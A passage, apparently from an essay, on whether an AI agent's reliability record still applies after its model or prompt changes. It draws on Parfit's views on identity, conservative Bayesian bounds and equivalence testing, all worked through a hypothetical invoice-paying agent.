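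*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) gives evidence that such markets go wrong. It examines registries built on ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain. Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent. On all three blockchains studied, the researchers found widespread signs of people using multiple identities to manipulate ratings.

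Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with constraints and surveillance. Cryptography would bind an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, and any change to these would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with a declared specification in real time, and restrict or stop the agent if it departed from that specification.

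The reset applies component identity strictly, so it has the same drawback for any agent that keeps updating its memory. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a "granularity problem" and leave it unresolved. Monitoring doesn't remove the need for a record either, because the company has to count how often the monitor misses a wrong account number.

The best reply is that a record can inform without punishing. A mechanic can use the failure record of a brand of brake pad, even though brake pads cannot be punished. Hu and colleagues partly concede this. They say that reputation is impossible as a basis for trusting an agent's commitments, but only "degraded" as a basis for predicting what it will do. They also accept that the reputation system RepuNet succeeded in simulations with stable identities and configurations, and they take this to confirm that reputation works when its preconditions hold.

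They list eight preconditions. The invoice company needs only some of them to predict failures from its own log:

| Precondition | Does the company need it? |
|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Only enough to know which configuration produced the record |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Yes |
| Repeated dealings with the same agent | No |
| Memory | The company must remember the failures; the agent need not |
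| Observable behaviour | Yes |
| Sensitivity to punishment | No |
| Identities that are costly to replace | No, because the company runs the agent itself |
| Others learn from the punishment | No |

Some reputation systems already try to make ratings more informative. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, which pools ratings from many users and gives older ones less weight. In a field study of 5,000 agents, its scoring rubric distinguished between agents, though a rubric can do that without predicting which of them will fail next month. Weighting ratings by age also accounts only crudely for changes to an agent, because yesterday's ratings keep almost all their weight even if the operator replaces the model tonight. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes records that depend on context, which would help prevent an agent's success at one kind of work from counting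 as evidence that it can be trusted with another.

Hu and colleagues have a much stronger case about agents run by strangers. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that exclusion, legal liability and the cost of re-entering a market can give an operator reason to protect a name even when identification is imperfect. But if a new identity is cheap enough, the threat of a bad reputation may not deter anyone.

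### Parfit on what matters in survival

The British philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether personal identity matters as much as people think. Most people assume they have a special reason to care about someone's future pain if they will be that person. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit starts by imagining a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A second machine, on Mars, then builds a perfect copy. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, and others regard it as death.

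He thinks they disagree only about how to describe what happens. On his view, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. He compares the question to asking whether an audio system is still the same one after he replaces some of its components. He already knows what has happened to the system, and the only question left is whether to call it the same.

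His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, such as physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance.
3. So personal identity cannot be what matters.

Parfit makes this conclusion easier to accept by imagining that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. They could do this in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of his brain, or they could remove the whole brain before inserting all the new cells. If a person survives only as long as his brain does, Parfit survives the first procedure, as the ship of Theseus survived its repairs, but not the second. Yet he ends up with the same new cells either way. The order of removing and inserting seems too trivial to matter in itself,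 so he concludes that his ceasing to exist would not matter either.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objected to the second premise. He argued that facts that are trivial in themselves might matter because together they make up something that matters, such as a person's survival. Parfit replied that this treats language as more important than reality, since it makes a fact matter only because it allows a certain word to apply. Johnston also argued that if everything consists in facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself, the premise implies that nothing matters. Parfit answered that the premise applies only to facts that are more closely related, in a way that is partly conceptual. Someone who knew all the facts about continuity and understood the word "person" could work out who was who, but knowing how every particle moved would not be enough.

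Parfit (1971) had already suggested in *Personal Identity* that what matters is a set of psychological relations rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of these links. Connectedness has degrees and is not transitive, so a man may be strongly connected to himself last year and hardly at all to himself at five. Both relations can hold between one person and two successors, as in the copying puzzle, whereas identity cannot. Not everyone agrees that this stops identity from being what matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Lewis and Parfit debated whether identity can still be what matters if, as Lewis held, there were two people all along.

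### Whether the record still bears on the agent

The same argument is easier to make for machines. Parfit observed that nobody thinks "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer, and the company's question about its agent doesn't involve a fear of death. Whether the agent is the same is a matter of its parts, history and behaviour. These facts matter to the decision about payments only insofar as they help predict future failures.

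A record therefore matters if it is still evidence about the system, meaning that learning how the old agent performed should change the company's estimate of how the new one will perform. This relation resembles connectedness more than identity in several ways. One record can be evidence about two copies, it can be weak or strong evidence about a changed agent, and its relevance can fade over a series of updates even though each version is a good guide to the next.

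Parfit's treatment of memory suggests how to read such a record. He defined "q-memory", which is like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's. A person with q-memories would have to ask whether an apparent memory came from a real experience and, if so, whose. The company can similarly ask whether the agent handled these 10,000 invoices as the log records, and which configuration it was using at the time. The second question is easy to forget when the result is stated as "our agent fails on 2% of invoices", which doesn't mention the configuration.

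Parfit stipulates all the relevant facts in advance, whereas the company doesn't know how often its new agent will fail. He himself distinguishes questions about what will happen from questions about what a word covers. A patient who asks whether a treatment will hurt is asking the first kind, while a passenger who knows he will be seasick on the Channel and wonders whether seasickness counts as pain is asking the second. "Is it still the same agent?" can be either. A manager may mean "Will it still send only one payment in a thousand to the wrong account?", and then she needs evidence. If she already has that evidence and is choosing between "version 2" and a new product name, her choice won't affect the losses from misdirected payments.

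Even if the company stops asking whether the modified agent is the same system, it still needs a reason to think that the old failures are a guide to the new ones before it relies on the old record. One reason could be that earlier changes of model hardly altered the number of misdirected payments. Such a reason may support relying on only part of the record.

Sometimes people need a verdict on identity anyway, such as when a contract promises a customer "the same agent". Parfit allows that the law might need such verdicts, and imagines a rule that an audio system remains the same if its new components cost less than half its original price. He calls such rules "mere decisions". They can settle a contract dispute, but the audio system rule, applied to the invoice agent, would still count it as the same agent after a $20 prompt change that tripled the number of payments to the wrong account.

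## The case for inheriting part of a record

Engineers had to decide how much an old record is worth long before there were AI agents, because software in power stations and railways also gets replaced. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, a record of past use counts only if the system and the conditions of use are both identical. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think one could reasonably call this "too Draconian". A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is only a little less relevant than before, though working out how much less is hard.

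The invoice company can still use part of its record after switching to a new model, without any calculation. Zhao distinguishes changes to a service's configuration, changes in how people use it and changes in how assessors judge its failures, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. The log of 10,000 invoices records which suppliers send invoices, in what formats and how often. A new model doesn't alter any of that, so the company can still use the log to pick a representative set of test invoices, but the new model does put the 2% failure rate in doubt.

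### Stating only what can be defended

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine an old record with new results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Each new result shifts probability towards the rates that made that result likely, so a run of successes makes low failure rates more probable. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

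The prior is the weak point, because hardly anyone could explain why a new agent has a 3% chance, rather than a 2% chance, of a failure rate between 4% and 5%. Assessors often choose a standard curve because it makes the mathematics easy, but the curve includes assumptions that nobody has examined. If the tests then produce few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. It has four steps:

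1. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, for example "I am 80% sure that this system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks".
2. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method considers all of them.
3. It updates each prior with the test results.
4. It reports the worst answer that any of them gives.

The prior that produces the worst answer is often strange, with all its probability on two or three failure rates. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that this prior is only the least favourable reading of what the assessor was willing to say, not a description of what the assessor believes. As the assessor defends more detailed beliefs, fewer priors fit them, and the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

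### The worst case for a system believed to be no worse

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to replacements, such as a new protection system for a nuclear reactor that does the same job as the old one. They added a no-worse-than-existing belief, which is the assessor's probability, *c*, that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

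In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old failure rate *p* exactly and has no other information about the new system. Let *X* be the new system's unknown failure rate. Its expected value, meaning the average of the possible rates weighted by their probabilities, is

E[*X*] = *c* × E[*X* | *X* ≤ *p*] + (1 − *c*) × E[*X* | *X* > *p*].

If the new system is no worse, its failure rate is at most *p*. If it is worse, nothing the assessor has said rules out a system that fails every time, so the rate could be as high as 1. Therefore

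E[*X*] ≤ *cp* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

The invoice agent's old failure rate was 2%. If the company is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate is (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 11.8%, assuming that a worse version would always fail. At 99% confidence, it is about 3.0%. Even with complete certainty it would be 2%, because "no worse" includes being exactly as bad as the old version.

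Nearly all of the 11.8% comes from the company's doubt about the new version. The bound would still be 10% even if the old agent had never failed. A longer or cleaner record for the old agent would therefore lower the bound very little, while a stronger argument that the update did no harm could lower it a lot.

The company doesn't know the old rate exactly either, and the two doubts add up. If α is the assessor's doubt that the old rate is at most *p*, Littlewood and colleagues' bound becomes 1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*), provided *c* is larger than α. If the company reads its earlier interval as 97.5% confidence that the old rate is at most 2.3%, then α = 0.025, and with *c* = 0.9 the worst case rises from 11.8% to 14.5%.

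These bounds are too high to justify unsupervised payments. The old agent sent 0.1% of payments to the wrong account, at a cost of $2,000 each. Even if the company is 99% confident that the new version makes this mistake no more often, the worst-case rate is 1.1%, or about $22 per invoice, which is more than the $4 cost of a clerk's check. The company would need to be about 99.9% confident to bring the expected loss from misdirected payments below $4.

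### What new results add

The first invoice would expose an agent that failed on everything, so the bound falls very quickly once the new version starts work. The table applies the same method to the invoice agent and again treats the old 2% as exact.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst-case expected failure rate before any new invoices | After ten new invoices without a failure |
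|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with a more reliable system. The assessor is 99% sure the old system fails at most once in 1,000 tasks and 90% sure the new one is no worse. The worst-case failure rate is 11.1% before any tests, 0.5% after ten clean tests and 0.104% after 1,000. It never drops below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has given no reason to think either system fails less often than that.

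The floor disappears if the assessor can defend some probability that the old system has no faults. In the same example, if that probability is 50%, the bound falls to about 0.004% after 10,000 clean tests. Nobody could defend such a probability for an agent that has failed 200 times. The company might defend one for a single kind of failure, such as paying an invoice twice, if simple, ordinary software blocks duplicates.

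The expected failure rate can be low even when there is a serious risk of a much higher one. In the worst case behind the 2.4% in the table, there is about a 4% chance that the new agent fails on 11% of invoices. A company that cares about this possibility should instead ask how confident it can be that the failure rate is below some limit. It also has to find the worst-case prior again, because the most pessimistic prior for one question can be optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad describe this kind of conservatism as relative, not absolute.

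Failures are a bigger difficulty for agents. The figures so far assume that the new version passes every test, but an agent with a 2% failure rate has only a 13% chance of processing 100 invoices without a failure. If the company has stated only the beliefs above, a single failure raises the worst-case failure rate to nearly 100%, even alongside 99 successes. This is because those beliefs allow a prior that gives a 90% probability to an agent that never fails and a 10% probability to one that almost always does, and a single failure rules out the first agent.

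The company can prevent this by also stating a minimum failure rate that it can defend. Suppose it is certain that the new version fails on at least 0.5% of invoices, because no agent it has tried has come close to a rate that low. If the new version then fails on 2 of 100 invoices, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 2.1%.

It also matters whether the log records what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Before any failure, an analysis that ignored this distinction was as cautious as one that included it. After a single failure, ignoring the distinction could make lost confidence look fairly easy to regain. An analysis that included it required up to about a thousand times as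 many further successes, and under weaker starting beliefs no number was enough. A company that logs "200 failures" without separating needless stops from misdirected payments could make the same mistake.

### Using the old record as the prior

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might reuse the probabilities they assigned to the old system's possible failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this is optimistic, although it looks cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

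For example, suppose the assessor thinks the old agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and gives the new agent the same prior. The new agent then completes 100 tasks without a failure. An agent that fails 10% of the time would almost never do that, so the assessor concludes that the new agent's failure rate is almost certainly 0.1%.

But if the old agent was bad, the new one could be better and still be bad. Suppose the new agent's failure rate is 0.1% if the old rate was 0.1%, and 1% if the old rate was 10%. It is no worse in either case, so this fits everything the assessor believes. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so the clean run is much weaker evidence against it than against an agent with a 10% rate. The expected failure rate after the run is 0.36%, more than three times what the shortcut gives.

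The error persists even with much more evidence. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's expected failure rate is 0.1% and the new one passes 100,000 tests. The worst-case expected rate is then 2.6 in 100,000, while the shortcut gives 0.9 in 100,000.

### Self-driving cars before and after an update

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how far a self-driving car has to travel without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States, human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A standard calculation by the research organisation RAND gives 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues' method gives 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and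 476 million if the assessor starts out only 10% confident of this.

They then supposed that the company updates the first version after it has completed its 69 million miles. The number of new fatality-free miles needed to support the same claim depends on how confident the assessor is that the update did no harm.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
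| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

In the last row, the new version has to drive more than twice as far as the first version did, even though the assessor already has 69 million good miles on record and thinks the new version is probably at least as safe. It might therefore seem better to discard the old record and start again.

The first version's 69 million miles were enough only because the assessor was already 90% confident that it met a very strict goal. The assessor has stated no such confidence in the new version and can only infer some from the first. With 90% confidence in the first version and 80% confidence that the new one is no worse, the new version's chance of meeting the goal could be as low as 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the assessor can directly defend 90% confidence in the new version, the calculation should include that as a further belief.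 Salako and colleagues found that adding it noticeably raised confidence in most of their examples.

More strangely, a longer record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. The worst-case prior includes the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one falls just short of the target. As the old version drives more miles without a fatality, this combination becomes more probable, because the record is evidence that the old version was almost perfect. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would rarely support such a belief, but nothing the assessor said had ruled it out.

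Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the problem by starting from a stronger belief, that the new version has probability *c* of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate. A longer clean record for the old version then always helps. But if the new version hasn't been tested, even an unlimited record can't raise the guaranteed confidence above *c*. An assessor who is 90% sure that an update did no harm can be at most 90% sure, on this basis, that the updated car meets the target.

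*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) estimates how much an old record is worth after conditions change. It criticises the "all-or-nothing" habit of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In its example, a car has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as rain and poor visibility, make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Here, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones.

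The benefit of a winter record levels off. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, close to the most any winter record could contribute. The car doesn't change in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. So the invoice company can't apply the ratio of 1,000 to 120 to a new model. Its ratio would be different, and would depend on its own beliefs, its failure rates and the number of invoices the new version has already handled.

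### Where the confidence could come from

The belief that a modified AI agent is no worse than the existing version could rest on what changed, on how earlier updates turned out, or on tests of the new version.

**What changed.** If every listed component is unchanged and the same sort of invoice keeps arriving, *c* should be close to 1, but not exactly 1, because somebody may have changed a part that isn't on the list. Correcting a comma in the prompt lowers *c* slightly, and switching to a new model lowers it much more.

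Some changes are unlikely to make a particular kind of failure more common. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor. The monitor can only prevent unsafe failures, so the new system's unsafe failures should be a subset of the old one's, whatever the old failure rate was. If the company adds a program that blocks payments to any account not on an approved list, misdirected payments should not become more common either. Needless stops probably will, because the list will sometimes be out of date. The company therefore needs a separate *c* for each kind of failure, close to 1 for misdirected payments and close to 0 for needless stops.

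Replacing the model with a newer one is more like Littlewood and colleagues' example of a replacement system built with better methods. Those methods usually produce better systems, but this one may be an unlucky exception, or the old one may have been unusually good. The expectation that newer models are better is about models in general, so it does not support the stronger belief that removed the strange result about cars. They add that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system worse if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. For example, a model that scores higher at reading invoices might send account numbers to the payment tool in a format that the tool misreads.

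A safeguard's own record may not carry over to a new model either. Zhao and colleagues note that a safety mechanism's success rate depends on which failures reach it, and that human supervisors may become less alert as a car improves. This matters little for an exact check against a list of approved accounts, but a clerk who samples the agent's payments may look less carefully after months without finding an error.

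The company can estimate *c* from how its earlier updates turned out. If it has updated its agent 20 times and 18 of the updates proved harmless, the estimate is about 0.9, but with so few updates the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 harmless updates in a row to support a *c* of 0.99. Those updates would also have to resemble the next one, so a history of reworded prompts is weak evidence about a new model. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent can become steadily more reliable on average even if some updates make it worse, so a good trend doesn't show that the latest update was harmless.

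**Tests of the new version.** The company can run both versions on the same invoices and compare their failures. If they fail in similar ways, or the new version fails less, *c* should rise. Salako and colleagues also describe harder tests, in which the types of task that cause the most failures come up more often than in real use. The company could include extra invoices from suppliers that have just changed banks, for example. If the invoices of each type are otherwise the same as real ones, the failure rate in these tests should be at least as high as in real use.

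The company can use each result only once. If it raised *c* from 0.9 to 0.99 because of 500 test invoices, it can't also enter them in the calculation as 500 new results.

In this approach, component identity and behavioural equivalence are both evidence for setting *c*. A matching list of components is a reason to set it higher even before the new version has done any work, and so are similar failures in tests, even if every component has changed. When the two kinds of evidence conflict, as when a new model passes a short test, the company can choose a value in between without declaring the agent the same or different.

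### Whether the number is guesswork

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to choose *c*. Littlewood and colleagues call the numbers in their own examples arbitrary, and they knew of no case in which anyone had stated the belief as a number, although engineers routinely rely on it informally. Before any new results, raising *c* from 90% to 99% cuts the invoice agent's worst-case failure rate from 11.8% to 3.0%, yet most people could not say which level of confidence better describes how sure they feel. A manager who wants to keep the agent working without review could pick the higher one.

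Assessors can abuse the wording of the belief in the same way, since similar statements can support quite different claims. Salako and colleagues say that assessors must not choose the wording that gives the best result, and should take their values from the history of similar systems. AI agents may not have much history of that kind yet.

I think the objection is fatal to using the formula by itself as a reason to trust an untested agent.

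The choice between 50% and 90% confidence matters much less once the new version has done some work. Before any new invoices, the worst-case failure rates for the two figures are 39 percentage points apart. After ten invoices without a failure, they are about 2 points apart. A company that can't decide between the figures can therefore let the agent handle a few supervised invoices first.

The company can also work backwards from the confidence it would need. Letting the untested agent make payments of any size required about 99.9% confidence, and seeing that nobody can defend that figure is much easier than deciding exactly how confident to be. Littlewood and colleagues recommend checking more optimistic methods in a similar way, by working out how much confidence in the new system those methods' answers would require.

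A wrong guess also costs less if the company extends the agent's permission in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose this for new systems such as self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Use is limited at first and widens as evidence of safe operation builds up. The invoice company could begin by letting the new version pay only invoices of up to $100 without review. At 99% confidence, the worst-case expected loss from misdirected payments would then be about $1.10 per invoice instead of $22, and needless stops and wrong amounts would add less than $1. The total is below the $4 cost of a clerk's check, so the company could accept the risk on small invoices while clerks keep checking the large ones.

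## Whether a test can show that two versions fail alike

Suppose clerks check 100 invoices that the old agent handled and 100 that the new one handled. They find 2 failures by the old agent and 6 by the new one. An engineer runs a standard significance test, finds no significant difference, and tells the manager that the two versions fail alike.

The engineer's arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In a significance test, the engineer assumes that both versions have the same failure rate, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Here the probability is about 28%, above the conventional 5% cutoff for significance. Chance could easily explain the gap, but so could a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in the new version's favour to nearly 11 points against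 it.

The less a company tests, the more likely it is to find no significant difference between two versions. If each version processes ten invoices, 0 failures against 3 is not a significant difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models are almost as good as the originals, warns that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". Its researchers committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

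### Putting the burden of proof on equivalence

Drug regulators faced this problem decades ago. A generic drug has to deliver about as much of its active ingredient to the blood as the original does, and a small, imprecise study will rarely find a significant difference between them. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out a method that starts from the opposite assumption, that the two products differ by too much. Applied to the invoice agent, it has five steps:

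1. The company sets the equivalence margin δ, say one percentage point, before it sees any results. Schuirmann left this choice to experts in the subject, not to the statistician.
2. It assumes that the new version's failure rate is either at least one point higher than the old version's or at least one point lower.
3. It measures the difference *d* between the two observed failure rates, and calculates the standard error *s*, which is the typical size of the chance error in *d*. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the observed rates and each version handled *n* invoices, then *s* = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*].
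4. It rejects "at least one point higher" if (δ − *d*)/*s* is 1.645 or more, and "at least one point lower" if (δ + *d*)/*s* is 1.645 or more. This cut-off gives each test a 5% risk of error.
5. It concludes that the versions are equivalent only if it can reject both.

The company can get the same answer more quickly by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking whether the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.

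A version may fail this test only because the company has too little evidence, so failing does not prove that the version is different. With 100 invoices per version, for example, the 90% interval would run from −3.3 to +3.3 points even if each version failed on exactly 2, so no version could pass with a one-point margin.

A non-inferiority test uses only one half of the procedure. The company tries to reject the hypothesis that the new failure rate is at least one point higher, and any lower rate is acceptable. This suits the decision about payments better, because the company has no reason to turn away an improved agent. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials in medicine, uses a stricter version in which the whole 95% interval must lie on the right side of the margin. That cuts the risk of wrongly approving a worse product from 5% to 2.5%.

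Two versions can have a statistically significant difference and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compares each model's performance in the two languages, with an equivalence margin of ten points. Four models differed significantly between the languages, by at most 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test. With enough puzzles, a researcher could detect a difference too small to matter. Whether ten points is small enough to ignore depends on the use. An invoice agent that failed on 11% of invoices instead of 2% would almost certainly pass with that margin if the test were large enough to estimate the difference precisely.

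### When more evidence makes a version harder to approve

Schuirmann argued against a rule that many drug researchers used at the time. They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and the study had enough power, meaning at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. The second condition excludes tiny studies, which makes the rule much better than a significance test alone. But as a study becomes more precise, even a harmless difference becomes significant, and the drugs fail the test. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6, but not if it is 2.

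*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a similar rule in a framework for checking whether a change to a prompt, model or tool has made an agent worse. The new version passes if the decline is not statistically significant and the test had enough power. It fails if the decline is both significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. Any other result is inconclusive.

Suppose the old invoice agent fails on 2.0% of invoices and the new one on 2.4%, and the company is willing to accept an increase of one point. With a 5% risk of error and 90% power, the two methods give these results:

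| Invoices per version | Failures, old and new | *AgentAssay*'s rule | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 and 120 | Pass | Pass |
| 10,000 | 200 and 240 | Inconclusive | Pass |

Under *AgentAssay*'s rule, the new version loses its pass because the company doubled the evidence in its favour. The observed difference is 0.4 points in both rows, but the upper end of the 90% interval has fallen from 0.88 to 0.74 points, so the company now has more reason to believe that the increase is below one point.

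*AgentAssay* better handles the simpler question of whether an agent's success rate is above a fixed threshold. Bhardwaj passes an agent only if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold. If the threshold is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials is rated "inconclusive", and one that succeeds in 180 of 200 passes. Here more evidence helps a good agent, and an "inconclusive" result means the engineer should keep testing instead of guessing.

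### How many invoices the company needs

To pass the non-inferiority test, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the two versions are equally reliable, chance will push the observed difference more than 1.282 standard errors above zero in only 10% of tests. For 90% power, the margin therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors wide. Writing *p* for the failure rate and *n* for the number of invoices per version, this gives

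*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ².

With a 2% failure rate and a one-point margin, *n* is about 3,360. An equivalence test can fail by chance in either direction, so the company has to allow for a 5% chance in each direction and use 1.645 in place of 1.282, which raises *n* to about 4,240.

| Failure rate | Margin | Invoices per version, equivalence | Invoices per version, non-inferiority |
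|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 4,240 | 3,360 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 17,000 | 13,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 86,500 | 68,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 216,000 | 171,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of invoices needed, because δ is squared. Rare failures vary less from sample to sample, which reduces that number, but they need a much smaller margin. A company that handles 50,000 invoices a year would need more than four years of invoices to show equivalence in the last row, and by then it would surely have changed the agent again.

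These figures assume that each invoice is an independent trial. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for medical trials that recruit whole groups of patients, such as everyone at one clinic. It multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the test invoices come in batches of 30 from each supplier and the correlation is only 0.02, the factor is 1.58, and the test needs about 6,700 invoices instead of 4,240.

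A new version that fails less often is easier to approve. If its true failure rate is 1.5%, it is 1.5 points below the 3% limit instead of 1 point below, and the non-inferiority test needs only about 1,310 invoices per version.

Bhardwaj estimates that a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check for complex agents on the most advanced models. A sequential test can reduce this cost, because the company looks at the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. In Bhardwaj's example, a fixed test needs 109 trials, while a sequential test needs an average of about 52 if the agent is still as good as before and 34 if its success rate has dropped by ten points.

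A sequential test needs stopping rules that account for repeated checks. If the company runs an ordinary test every evening and stops the first time the agent passes, a bad version has many chances to pass by luck.

### Giving both versions the same invoices

The company can use fewer invoices in the test if both versions process the same ones. Some invoices are hard for any agent, and if each version gets different invoices, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. Using the same invoices removes this source of error.

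Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, work out how much this saves. They call a task a flip if one version gets it right and the other gets it wrong. When two versions are equally good, the variance of the observed difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

*f*/*n* if both versions do the same tasks, and 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* if they do different ones,

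where *f* is the share of tasks that flip. Take the earlier example of two versions that each fail on 200 of 10,000 invoices and share 120 of those failures. The other 160 failures are flips, so *f* is 1.6%, compared with 3.92% for 2*p*(1 − *p*). The equivalence test then needs about 1,730 invoices instead of 4,240. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, *f* would be 3.92% and the company would save nothing.

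Kübler and colleagues look for declines by comparing two versions' results on the same tasks. Their method, based on McNemar's test, counts only the flips, which are tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, about half of the flips should go each way. In one experiment, they reduced the numerical precision of part of a Llama model's calculations and compared its answers to 25,282 questions with the original's. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but if the versions were equally good, such an imbalance of flips would occur less than once in 50,000 tests.

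We can learn little from the number of flips alone. Another compressed version of the same model flipped almost as many results, 8.7% compared with 9.0%, but its accuracy did not fall. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original model with nothing changed, 1.3% of the results still flipped, and different hardware or serving software raised the figure to as much as 2.8%.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping tasks whose results never flip between right and wrong, since they cost money without helping to detect a decline. In ten slightly randomised runs on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 never flipped. Removing these nearly halved the benchmark and kept most of the flips that compression caused. If the invoice company used this method, it could not apply its one-point margin for all invoices unchanged to the difficult half. It would also have to check that the dropped invoices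 are safe to leave out when testing the new version, which may have weaknesses that the old one lacked.

Paired tests can show equivalence as well as decline. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares how models turn the same 635 written rules into automated workflows. The researchers set an equivalence margin of five points. GPT-5.3-chat, with supporting software, was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. The best set-up with the older GPT-4.1 was not, and would have needed a margin of twelve points. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so their intervals do not include the variation between runs of the same model.

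That omission matters more for agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that repeating a test can change an agent's tool calls and reasoning as well as its final answer, and that current tools give engineers limited help in replaying a failure. The invoice company also can't let both agents pay the same invoice, so it has to run at least one with a simulated payment system. The result then depends on how closely the simulation matches the real system.

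### A margin for each kind of harm

The two agents that each failed on 200 of 10,000 invoices made different mistakes, but the difference between their overall failure rates is zero, with a 90% interval from −0.33 to 0.33 percentage points. The new agent therefore easily passes a test with a margin of one percentage point.

The table applies the tolerances suggested earlier for each kind of failure, and treats them as non-inferiority margins.

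| Kind of failure | Old and new | Margin | 90% interval for the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stop | 150 and 100 | 0.5 points | −0.76 to −0.24 | No worse |
| Wrong amount | 40 and 40 | 0.1 points | −0.15 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| Wrong account | 10 and 60 | 0.05 points | 0.36 to 0.64 | Worse |

Payments to the wrong account rose by 0.5 points, and even the lower end of the interval is seven times the margin, so the company should reject the new agent. If the company had used the one-point margin for wrong accounts too, the agent would have passed, because the whole interval is below one point. At $2,000 per misdirected payment, that margin would allow an extra $20 of losses per invoice.

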